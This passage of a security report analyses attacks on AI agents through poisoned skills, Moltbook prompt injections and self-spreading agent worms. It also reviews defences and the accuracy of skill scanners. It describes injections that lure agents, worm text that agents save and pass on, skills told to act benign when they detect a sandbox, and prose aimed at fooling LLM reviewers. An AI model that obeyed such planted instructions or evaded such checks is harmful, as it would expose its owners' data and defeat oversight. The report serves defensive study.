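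AIR's headline claim of "millions of agents affected" needs qualification. GitHub replied that it rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, which blocks the attack on the first three agents for any plugin hosted there. The researchers answered that Copilot supports other hosts, and Bitbucket and privately run git servers do allow such names. Still, presumably far fewer people had a plugin from a vulnerable host than used one of the four agents. AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four agents, but not on real users.

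AIR showed the parts of the attack separately, from planting or hijacking an add-on to defeating its pin, although Help Net Security also quotes AIR's claim that "the chain is proven end to end". AIR's June experiment did not need to defeat a pin because the skill's files never changed.

### What each defence covers

The table shows what each defence can do against the three kinds of change.

| Defence | A linked page changes | The publisher releases a hostile version | The delivered files differ from the reviewed ones |
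|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pinning | No protection | Keeps the old version until someone accepts a new pin | Works if the agent checks what it received |
| Publisher's signature | No protection | Fails if the publisher, or a thief with the key, signs the new version | Works only if the attacker cannot sign |
| Review of every update | No protection | Works if the reviewer recognises the threat | No protection |
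| Local copies of linked content | Works for the saved pages | No protection | No protection |
| Blocking remote instructions | Works if something other than the model enforces it | Helps only if the attack needs a blocked address | Helps only if the attack needs a blocked address |

A pin works only if the agent calculates the hash of the files it has received, $F$, and compares it with the reviewed hash, $h$:

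$$H(F) = h$$

The agents in Plugin4Shell used $h$ to request the files but never made this comparison. The hash also has to cover every file in the skill, because the Paperclip operator put the hostile command in a secondary document. An owner who pinned one of those skills on 5 July would have kept the clean text, but pinning it on 12 July would have preserved the attack.

Pinning also delays legitimate fixes. Trent (2026) recommends in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* turning off automatic updates where the software does not fully verify what it downloads. This makes sense for plugins, but owners should still update the agent itself, because Anthropic and OpenAI delivered their fixes through agent updates.

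#### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets an owner check who approved a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. Suppose Ana, who writes the weather skill, signs each version with a private key that only she has. The owner in Porto checks the signature with her public key. Version 1 only fetches the forecast. Version 2 also tells the agent to copy the owner's address book to Ana's server.

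The signature on version 2 is valid because Ana signed those files and they arrived unchanged. A valid signature shows which key approved the files (their origin) and that nobody has altered them since (their integrity), so the check would fail if a stranger changed even one word in transit. It doesn't show what the author intended, or even that the author was the one using the key. If a thief took Ana's key and signed a third version, the check would still succeed, although Ana had never seen that version.

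The Paperclip operator exploited a similar limit on PyPI. The public source code of one package was harmless, but an automated process on GitHub instead published files that the operator had uploaded by hand, which contained a password stealer. PyPI accepted them through OIDC, a system that confirms which automated process is uploading a package. The confirmation was accurate, since the files did come from the operator's project.

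Signatures are still useful. A look-alike publisher can't sign as the real Paperclip, though it can sign under its own similar name, and users may not notice the difference. A reviewer can also sign the hash of the files they inspected, which ties their judgement to one exact version. Vouching between agents would need something like this, or a recommendation could carry over to files the recommender never saw.

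#### Reviewing updates

Reviewing each new version directly addresses what happened on skills.sh. Anyone comparing the Paperclip clone before and after 11 July would have seen seven identical new setup guides, each with instructions for agents to run a program from the internet. Daily rescans can automate part of this review.

The number of updates makes it difficult to recheck every changed skill on a large marketplace. If each of the 64,000 skills on ClawHub in May changed once a month, reviewers would have more than 2,000 updates to read every day. A company that uses 50 skills could review its updates much more easily. The Hacker News recommends that organisations supply skills from a single source they control and check them again whenever anything changes. But such a review would not have stopped Plugin4Shell, in which the reviewer saw harmless files and the agent received different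 ones.

#### Saving or blocking outside content

A reviewer can save a linked page inside the skill's folder and point the agent at the copy. If AIR's reviewers had done this, agents would have kept reading Google's real documentation after AIR changed the page. A pin would also have covered the saved copy.

However, the agent would miss later updates, as it would with a saved copy of Moltbook's instruction file. According to the brand-landingpage skill, Stitch's software was still changing, which is a good reason for an honest skill to read the live page. A saved guide may also include an instruction to install the latest version of a package, and that package can change. A saved copy would be no use for a weather forecast.

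The remaining option is to stop skills from taking instructions from outside pages. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch such pages, because the content can change after the check. Warning the model would not reliably enforce this, so it would be safer to run the agent in a sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses and requires permission before running downloaded code.

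Such a sandbox would have kept agents away from AIR's page unless someone had approved the address by mistake. It would have been less reliable against the Paperclip clones, because their setup guide also offered the altered software through GitHub, which most programmers would have approved. The restrictions would suit the weather skill, which needs only one forecasting service, but a skill for general web research could hardly work under them.

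## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A poisoned skill usually reaches a new agent because its publisher advertised it or a registry ranked it highly. Some hostile instructions also tell each agent that follows them to pass them on in a post, a direct message or a recommendation of the skill. The attacker then only has to reach the first few agents directly.

Morris II, a laboratory worm that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented in 2024, spread in a similar way through email before OpenClaw existed. It put self-copying text in an email. An AI email assistant stored the message, retrieved it later while writing another email, and copied the text into the new one, which carried it to the next assistant. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the copying stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email, and the attacker never gained lasting control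 of the assistant. Persistent agents are more exposed to both continued copying and lasting control, because they can save the text in a file that they reload and they have tools for acting on it.

### The wake-up skill

On 5 February 2026, VirusTotal described a ClawHub skill called wake-up as a "semantic worm", which spreads by persuading language models instead of exploiting a software flaw. The skill invited agents to join a "collective consciousness", and its SKILL.md file contained instructions to recruit others. Each new agent's registration recorded which agent had referred it, and the operator's server kept a count of "infections". VirusTotal compared the arrangement to multi-level marketing.

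The skill also added a checklist to the agent's scheduled check-in. Every four hours, the agent was to contact the operator's server, upload data and look for new instructions. VirusTotal thought the skill was probably an art project or a social experiment, but the operator could have changed the instructions at any time, as Moltbook could with its own file.

There is no confirmed case of wake-up spreading. VirusTotal does not say how many agents joined or identify any agent that recruited another. The operator's own infection count would not be proof, because an operator can set such a count to any number.

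### Injections on Moltbook

Hostile instructions posted on the Moltbook forum can reach many agents. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula examined 19,802 posts from the forum's first days, 28 to 31 January. They found prompt injections in 506 of them (2.6%). If these posts had been spread evenly, an agent that fetched the 15 newest posts would have encountered at least one injection about a third of the time.

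Many of the injections were crude. One account published 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, with instructions for agents to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. An upvote can spread a message without any agent copying it, because it may move the post up the feed. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler said that somebody had instructed the worst accounts to behave this way.

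Riegler and Gautam conclude that manipulation between agents is "effective and scalable", but they counted posts, not agents that obeyed them. They also don't explain how they identified the 506 posts. In a separate count, one account wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing commands for agents to run. Tran (2026) overstates this finding in *Lessons from Moltbook* by attributing most of the prompt injection to a single actor.

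Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes how attackers drew agents towards such posts. Some wrote about AI awakening, which attracted many replies, and others claimed their post was already popular. One account said its owner abused it and that it would publish his cryptocurrency key in revenge. Agents that looked through the account's other posts found instructions to build a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents replied with warnings. Zenity did not establish whether any agent had followed the instructions.

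### A test that counted visits

In its later Moltbook study, Zenity Labs recorded what agents did as well as what they read. The researchers published posts with a link to a page they controlled and counted the visits. Getting the posts seen was hard because the "Hot" list barely changed and cryptocurrency spam buried new posts within minutes. A new account could post only once every two hours, and Moltbook suspended accounts that repeated themselves.

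The researchers therefore tested their drafts offline. They saved a copy of Moltbook's feed, replaced one post with a draft, and had agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude models read the result. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Stories and open questions about how agents work did better. The researchers then published varied versions from several accounts and used those accounts to upvote the posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' own accounts.

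In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries. Of these addresses, 468 were in the United States. Zenity treats each address as one agent, although several agents can share an address and one agent can use several. In its own conclusion, Zenity refers to "hundreds" of agents. It says it recorded only agents' requests but doesn't explain how it excluded people and web crawlers.

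This is much better evidence than a count of hostile posts, because something had to open the link. But nobody knows how many agents saw the posts and ignored them, so the share that obeyed is unknown. Opening a link is also a small action that an agent might take while browsing normally. Fewer agents would probably have followed an instruction to send money.

Some agents republished variations of Zenity's posts. Zenity links to three examples but gives no total. In Zenity's account, the researchers spread the posts mostly through their own accounts, and a large enough campaign could reach 1,000 agents even if none of them passed the message on.

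### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how readily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, $R$, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For an instruction that spreads between agents, it can be written as

$$R = n \times p \times q$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents that read one infected agent's message, $p$ is the chance that a reader obeys it, and $q$ is the chance that an agent that obeys also passes it on. Suppose 200 agents read the message, 2% of them obey, and half of those pass it on. Four agents obey and two pass it on, so $R$ is 2. The number of new carriers doubles each round, so the tenth round adds 1,024.

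$R$ counts only the agents that pass the message on. In this example, another two agents obey each message without passing it on, and their owners may lose just as much.

Now suppose that a share $s$ of agents never obeys, perhaps because their owners have installed a good defence. If these agents are spread evenly among the readers, each carrier recruits only $R(1-s)$ others. The spread shrinks when that number is below 1, which means

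$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

With an $R$ of 2, more than half the agents have to resist to prevent runaway growth. If 60% do, each carrier creates 0.8 new carriers on average, and an outbreak that starts with one carrier ends with about five. A large campaign can still do harm, because an attacker who starts with 1,000 carriers would end up with about 5,000.

The 200 readers, the 2% and the one half are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. There appears to be no published measurement of $R$ on a live network of agents. We can't calculate it from Zenity's test, because Zenity reports neither the number of readers nor the number of agents that republished the posts.

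### A worm in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues measured part of the process on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. An infected agent had up to three attempts to infect a new one, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The researchers counted a success only if the new agent saved the worm's text in its operating rules, carried out the hostile action after a restart, and passed the text on. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

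The researchers also let the worm pass from agent to agent for up to five hops, using Minimax-M2.5, their default model:

| How the infected agent passed the worm on | Success rate, all five models | Average number of hops, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a poisoned skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| Sent the text in a message | 55% | 3.0 |
| Shared a link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |

Recommending a skill worked best on both measures. Each new agent downloaded the same files, so the instructions did not change. In direct messages, models reworded the text as they passed it on, and it gradually lost its authority, so an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from another agent.

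Zhang and colleagues multiply each model's measured success rate by an assumed five contacts per agent to get an $R$ of 2.0 to 4.2. With one attempt per contact, Kimi-K2.5's success rate was 22%, which would lower its $R$ from 2.0 to 1.1. With one contact per agent, $R$ would be below 1 for every model. The five-contact assumption also underlies their projection that 95% to 97% of 40,000 agents would end up infected if owners cleaned up only 5% of infections per round. They acknowledge that real channels are busier than their test network and that people might step in, both of which would slow the worm.

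Blocking a worm's hostile action does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In an experiment that restricted shell commands, the hostile action never ran, but agents still saved the worm's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An agent could therefore infect others without its owner seeing any damage.

### Spread by conversation alone

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions could spread through ordinary messages between agents. The researchers paired an infected agent with a clean one, let the two talk, and then wiped the conversation. They paired the next clean agent with one of the newly infected agents. The hostile texts included instructions to leave a cryptocurrency advertisement on the machine or delete files from the user's home folder. The researchers had used another language model to improve these texts over several rounds,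 so the texts were stronger than an attacker's first draft would be.

The first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings when the text was in SOUL.md and 17% when it was in another file. In most of the failures with another file, the infected agent didn't pass the text on, often because it missed or dismissed the instruction to do so. If each meeting succeeds with probability $p$, the infection grows when carriers meet more than $1/p$ agents on average, so at 55%, two meetings each would be enough.

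The agents in this experiment had little else to do. When the researchers gave them coding tasks, infected agents often did the work without passing the message on. Spread also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text, even when the researchers had put it in Sonnet's own SOUL.md, and warned the other agent about it. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model.

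In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning in SOUL.md about self-spreading ideas almost stopped the spread, even after the researchers tried to develop texts that could overcome it. Zhang and colleagues had much less success with written rules. Their strongest set, which told agents not to change their own files at a stranger's request, reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. With five contacts per agent, that would still give an $R$ of 1.85. The experiments used different models, wording and methods of attack, so it is unclear why the warning worked so much better than the rules. Zhang and colleagues' rules were least effective against recommended skills, which *Mind Viruses* did not test, so a warning that works against messages may not work against skills.

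The results were very different on a forum. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and tried to develop messages that would spread through its posts. None succeeded, because agents were more suspicious there, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and an infected agent's own posts diluted the message. Only a hybrid attack had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. It relied partly on conventional malware, getting agents to run an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md.

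Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading messages on the real Moltbook. They found several attempts but no evidence that any spread very successfully. This suggests that $R$ for such messages was usually below 1 there, though it isn't a measurement.

An attacker may not need a self-spreading message on a forum, since it is easier to flood the feed from many accounts, as Zenity did. Papadopoulos and colleagues think such messages would be more useful inside a company, where an outsider might reach only the agent that answers customers' emails and would need it to influence an agent with access to the company's accounts. When they tested this kind of chain in a team of six coding agents, messages spread much less if the infected agent could contact only one other agent, but they sometimes still reached the rest.

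### What the formula leaves out

#### Uneven attention

An average of 200 readers can hide large differences. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) measured inequality on Moltbook with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has an equal share and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.779 for posts and 0.935 for karma, the forum's reputation score.

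Suppose 99 of 100 infected agents have 20 readers each and the last has 18,020. The average is still 200, so $R$ is still 2 with the invented rates from before. But each of the 99 recruits only 0.2 agents on average, while the last recruits about 180. Most outbreaks would die out, but one that reached a popular account could become very large. Removing that account's post would prevent far more infections than protecting a random agent.

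A post that remains popular also gets several chances to infect the same agent. Zenity saw posts stay near the top of Moltbook for more than 17 days while agents fetched them repeatedly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, allowing up to three attempts raised the worm's success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. But those attempts were conversations, and long conversations are rare on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. An infected agent on Moltbook would therefore seldom answer a doubtful reader's questions the way the laboratory worm did.

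#### Shared models and shared owners

An obedience rate of 2% could mean that every agent has a 2% chance of obeying, or that 2% of agents run a model that always obeys and the rest run models that never do. $R$ would start at the same value in both cases, but in the second case the message could never infect more than 2% of agents. Both laboratory studies found large differences between models, which suggests that real networks are somewhere in between.

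The danger is greatest when most agents run the same model, because a message that works on one will probably work on many others. Adding more agents that run the same model therefore gives a network little extra protection. However, a developer who fixes the weakness can protect all of them with one update.

Agents can also share an owner. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found only 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Two hundred accounts that read a post could therefore belong to a handful of people who give all their agents the same settings. If one of those people adds a good warning to those settings, dozens of agents may become resistant at once.

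#### Messages that change

The formula also assumes that the message stays the same as it spreads. In the conversation experiments, agents often retold it in their own words. After several retellings, a message about American technological dominance became advice about the Linux system the agents ran on. Some messages spread just as well after losing most of their original meaning, so a high rate of spread does not show that the harmful part survived. In longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues also found some evidence that messages changed in ways that helped them spread.

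Attackers can prevent this drift by telling agents to copy the text exactly, or by having them recommend a skill or a link. They can also change the message on purpose, as the operator of wake-up could have done, and a filter for the old wording would then miss the new version. But a worm that depends on one server or registry listing is easier to stop, because removing that server or listing cuts off new instructions or copies.

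## How scanners judge a skill and how often they are right

A scanner can stop a poisoned skill before any agent installs or recommends it. Its detection rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Both are needed to judge a scanner, because one that flagged every skill would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

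Scanners match patterns, trace data through code, have a language model assess the skill, or run it and observe its behaviour. Many combine several of these methods. A hypothetical skill called receipt-sorter illustrates the differences. It is advertised as a tool for filing its owner's receipts by month, and one of its scripts does that. Another reads the file that holds the owner's cloud-storage keys, encodes the contents and sends them to the skill author's server.

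### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes text or bytes that often occur in malware. YARA is a widely used tool for writing and running such rules. A rule might match any file that names a common location for keys and contains a command for sending data. Receipt-sorter would probably trigger this rule, and so would a legitimate backup skill that needs the same keys to log in.

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran public YARA rules on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and counted a skill as flagged only if it set off at least 11 alerts. The rules still flagged 49 of the harmless skills, along with 73 of the malicious ones. Harmless skills set off 106 alerts on average and malicious ones only 60, so a high alert count does not indicate that a skill is malicious. Other static scanners, which inspect a skill's files without running them, also raise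 many false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) measured false-positive rates of 17% and 50% for two of them on 1,500 harmless files.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) looked into why this happens. One scanner reported code injection whenever a Python script called the standard function for preparing a text search, because the function's name includes "compile". It also mistook dummy passwords in test files for leaked ones.

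Rules also miss harmful requests written in ordinary prose, and they can't match a file that the scanner never opens. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that two scanners missed the skill omnicogg because its padded README exceeded their size limits.

### Tracing data through scripts and instructions

Data-flow analysis checks whether a script sends the keys it reads, whereas a pattern rule detects only that the script reads keys and sends something. The scanner labels the value read from the sensitive file and follows it through each step of the code. In receipt-sorter, the label passes through the encoding step and reaches the network request.

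Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combine this analysis with four other checks: risky patterns, statistics that suggest encrypted content, unusual combinations of code libraries, and mismatches between what a skill declares and what its code does. The overall score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\hat{s}_i + b$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the score from check $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a bonus of up to 10 points when several checks find something. SkillsMetric flags a skill at 25 points out of 100. Data flow has the largest weight, 0.30, so a complete chain from reading to sending earns 30 points and is enough on its own.

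The test set had 2,000 real skills, which the researchers treated as harmless, and 266 malicious ones that they made themselves, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. SkillsMetric caught 62% of the malicious skills, with a false-positive rate that works out at about 5%. It caught 26 of 28 data thefts but only 5 of 12 prompt injections. It caught none of the 11 attacks that deleted files or damaged their permissions, since a script that deletes a user's projects looks much like one that deletes temporary files. The counts for individual attack types are small, so their detection rates are rough.

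Chen and colleagues then scored 138,133 real skills and flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools. The scan covered only SKILL.md files, so it would have missed receipt-sorter's second script.

The author of receipt-sorter could also split the theft in two. SKILL.md would tell the agent to pass the key file to a backup script, and the script would upload whatever file it received. Neither half looks malicious alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, built a scanner called SCS for this problem. A language model translates each written instruction into operations from a short fixed list. The split theft would become

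$$v_0 = \mathrm{read\_file}(\text{keys}), \qquad \mathrm{http\_post}(\text{server},\, v_0)$$

The shared variable $v_0$ shows that the skill sends what it has just read. SCS combines these operations with the bundled code in a single graph and labels each value by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and what it can be used for. Fixed rules then flag dangerous combinations, such as a sensitive value reaching an outside server. The five models the researchers tried correctly translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of a sample of 400 instructions.

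Zhao and colleagues tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, all of which they checked by hand. It caught 95.2% of the malicious skills, averaged over the five models, and 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless skills. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard was right slightly more often when it flagged a skill (82.0%), but it caught fewer of the malicious ones (84.3%).

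### Review by a language model

A model can review a skill by checking whether the skill's actions suit its purpose. Receipt-sorter should fail this check because sorting receipts doesn't require cloud keys. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) prompts a model to check whether the description matches what the skill does, whether the purpose justifies the permissions, and whether the text contains hidden instructions. The model must answer with one word, SAFE or MALICIOUS.

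Using a language model to review skills can work very well. In *AgentTrap* (2026), a model reviewer caught 80 of 91 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2 of 50 harmless ones. Cisco's static scanner caught 26 and wrongly flagged 5, and VirusTotal flagged nothing. But the same researchers designed the reviewer and the test, and other studies found weaker results. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a small open model, Qwen3 8B, to Cisco's scanner, the number of malicious skills it caught fell from 73 to 68, and the number of harmless skills it flagged rose from 33 to 40 out of 60. In Zhao and colleagues' test, AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate ranged from 61.5% to 94.0% depending on the model behind it, so it is hard to judge such a scanner's accuracy without knowing which model it uses.

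A dishonest author can make reading the cloud keys look reasonable by describing receipt-sorter as a filing and backup tool. The author can also address the reviewer directly. The prompt in *Agent Skill Security* puts the skill's own description and instructions between the questions and the request for a verdict, so the reviewer would read a paragraph claiming that a security team has already approved the skill in the same prompt as its own instructions. The reviewer is open to prompt injection too, because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, as *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) notes.

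A careful reviewer may treat such a paragraph as evidence that the skill is malicious, and the prompt does ask about attempts to manipulate other models. It is unclear how often skill authors manage to persuade current reviewers. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the software behind ClawHub's checks, runs its reviewing agent in an isolated container by default, which limits the damage a hijacked reviewer could do but doesn't protect its verdict. SCS goes further by having the model translate the instructions and fixed rules decide the verdict, although a persuasive skill might still get the model to leave out a step.

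### Running the skill in a sandbox

In a sandbox test, an agent uses the skill with dummy files while monitoring software records which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. Sending the dummy keys reveals that receipt-sorter is malicious, however innocent its description sounds.

Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much such evidence helps by giving the same group of reviewing models different material about the same 140 skills:

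| Material given to the reviewing models | Malicious skills caught, out of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox records improved the results in both columns. The sandbox blocked actions that could do real harm but recorded that the skill had tried them, so a blocked theft could still count against it. When reviewers had only the pattern matches, they were so reluctant to flag skills that they missed most of the attacks, perhaps because they took a lack of serious matches as reassurance.

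In July 2026, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported in *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) that disguised malicious skills passed most install-time scanners. Their own defence, SkillDetonate, tracks sensitive data from the moment a skill reads it:

1. An agent carries out the skill's instructions in a sandbox.
2. When it opens a sensitive file, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the real contents.
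3. Any program that reads the marker counts as marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards. Encoding or encrypting the data doesn't remove the mark. If the agent repeats the marker in its own text, SkillDetonate can follow it there too.
4. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, the agent receives and follows those as well.
5. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list. It also flags a skill that writes outside its permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source.

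Because the verdict depends on what the operating system recorded, a reassuring paragraph in SKILL.md can't change it directly.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of 450 synthetic attacks, which included plain and disguised versions of the same skills, and wrongly flagged about 2% of 150 harmless samples. It caught 89% of attacks that used a further disguise designed by another group. The tracking mainly prevents false alarms. When the researchers switched it off, the false-positive rate rose to 16%, because skills that opened a sensitive file and also used the network appeared to be stealing data. A test takes about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner.

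SkillDetonate detected 87% of the real malicious skills it was tested on. The Hong Kong team took these from the 703 that *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had gathered from public sources, leaving out 81 whose harmful effect the team could not reproduce on a single Linux machine. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been 77%.

Most misses happened because the agent read the hostile instruction but didn't act on it, so there was nothing to record. A model that ignores hostile instructions is therefore safer for its owner but less useful for testing skills. Other skills needed a live server or an account that the sandbox didn't provide. A skill can also include instructions for the agent to check whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, to behave well.

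### MalSkillBench

MalSkillBench compares many scanners on the same large set of skills. The malicious half contains the 703 real malicious skills, 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and 3,214 that a language model generated to cover 108 combinations of attack method, aim and hiding place. Guo and colleagues ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if they found evidence of the intended behaviour. The harmless half contains 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

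| Scanner | Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

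The scanners that use a language model caught far more malicious skills but also raised far more false alarms. A harmless skill may also install a helper program, run commands or ask for a password, and the models often failed to distinguish when that was justified. Nearly all of these scanners were worse at detecting attacks written purely as instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of attacks in code but 75% of prompt injections. Guo and colleagues also tested tools built for other purposes, with poor results. One prompt-injection detector flagged every malicious skill, but also all 4,000 harmless ones.

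VirusTotal's 0.1% is too low to be a general figure. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal flags were less likely to be in the set. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report that VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean.

### Why scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills: VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a static scanner. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half, but 82% of those were flagged by only one. Just 468 skills were flagged by all three.

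The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal compares bundled files with known malware, so it would probably miss receipt-sorter if its script were newly written. The static scanner looks for risky code. SkillSpector reads the instructions and warns about how much power a skill gives the agent, so its warning can be accurate even when the skill isn't malicious. It gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies meeting notes to the owner's computer, but ClawHub rated that skill clean. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14.

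A language model, usually GPT-5.5, produced those ratings after reading the scanners' results, and no human checked the published labels, so the ratings do not prove what the skills do. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes a related point about clean results, which mean only that nothing was flagged.

Scanners are sometimes wrong. OpenClaw's documentation for ClawScan uses a test skill from the security company Trail of Bits. The skill offers to summarise a spreadsheet and also prints every environment variable, where programs often keep keys. SkillSpector advised caution, but Cisco's scanner found no problems and called the skill safe.

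Owners who browse skills.sh face similar disagreements. *SkillSecurer* (2026) examined 954 popular skills there. At least one of three auditors, Snyk, Socket and Gen, had flagged 378 of them, but Socket had flagged only 58 and Gen 68. The skills had no confirmed labels, so these counts can't show which auditor was right.

### Synthetic attacks and real ones

Researchers have good reasons to make their own malicious skills to test scanners. In Guo and colleagues' collection of real malicious skills, 87% delivered malware and two accounts had published 81% of them, so a scanner could score well by recognising a couple of campaigns. VirusTotal caught 88% of the real skills but only about 7% of the rest of the benchmark. It ranks near the bottom on the full set, though it would be among the best scanners if only the real skills were counted.

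The full set also doesn't show how often an owner will meet each kind of attack, because it gives roughly equal space to attacks that criminals use constantly and attacks they may never use. A language model wrote the generated skills from a limited stock of templates and examples, so a scanner might learn to recognise their style. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, tested trained detectors on skills from sources they had not seen. They caught about 95% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62% to 64% of the harmless ones. On the same test, Cisco's scanner flagged 1.1% of the harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones, and SkillSpector caught no malicious skills.

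Harmless test skills can be too easy as well. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills that the researchers had generated. Zhao and colleagues ran SkillFortify on their 117 real harmless skills, and the results imply that it flagged 80 of them. The two tests may have counted flags differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

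The labels can be wrong too, though this seems a smaller problem. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found no malicious content in six skills labelled malicious across two benchmarks. Two of the six were from MalSkillBench's 3,214 generated skills.

SkillDetonate detected 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real ones, a modest drop by these standards. Its false-positive rate is less certain, because all the harmless samples came from the synthetic benchmark.

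### How many flags are right?

An owner who sees a warning wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called precision, depends on how common malicious skills are as well as on the scanner. If $m$ is the share of skills that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,m}{d\,m + f\,(1-m)}$$

The table applies SkillDetonate's 97% and 2% to 100,000 skills. It uses Koi's estimate for ClawHub at the height of ClawHavoc, 11.9%, and Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.16%.

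| | 11.9% malicious | 0.16% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 11,900 | 160 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 11,543 | 155 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,762 | 1,997 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 7% |

The scanner is the same in both columns. In the second, there are so many harmless skills that 2% of them far outnumber all the malicious ones.

The 7% is uncertain because SkillDetonate's false-positive rate comes from only three false alarms in 150 runs, and the published percentages suggest that these runs covered 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.7%, so the share of flags that are right could be anywhere from 18% down to 3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does the same arithmetic for another kind of attack, recommends reporting precision over a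 range of base rates because the real one is rarely known.

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners built to stop them* calls the 2% false alarm rate low enough for a check that runs once at installation. That is fair for a developer who installs three skills a month and would see a false alarm about once every year and a half. The same rate creates far more work for a registry. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need nine working weeks to review the 2,152 flags in the second column, with about 13 false alarms for every malicious skill. After a dozen harmless skills in a row, a tired reviewer may approve the next one without checking it properly. *Context Matters* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can also confuse users and reduce their trust.

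Results from real registries show the same effect. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, which uses the same 157 confirmed skills as Liu and colleagues, calculates that at most 1.1% of one rule-based scanner's flags could have been right, even if it had found every malicious skill. When Zhao and colleagues ran SCS on 66,157 ClawHub skills, it flagged 2,473. They confirmed 627 of these (25%) as malicious after sandbox runs and a manual review, compared with 80% of flagged skills in their balanced test.

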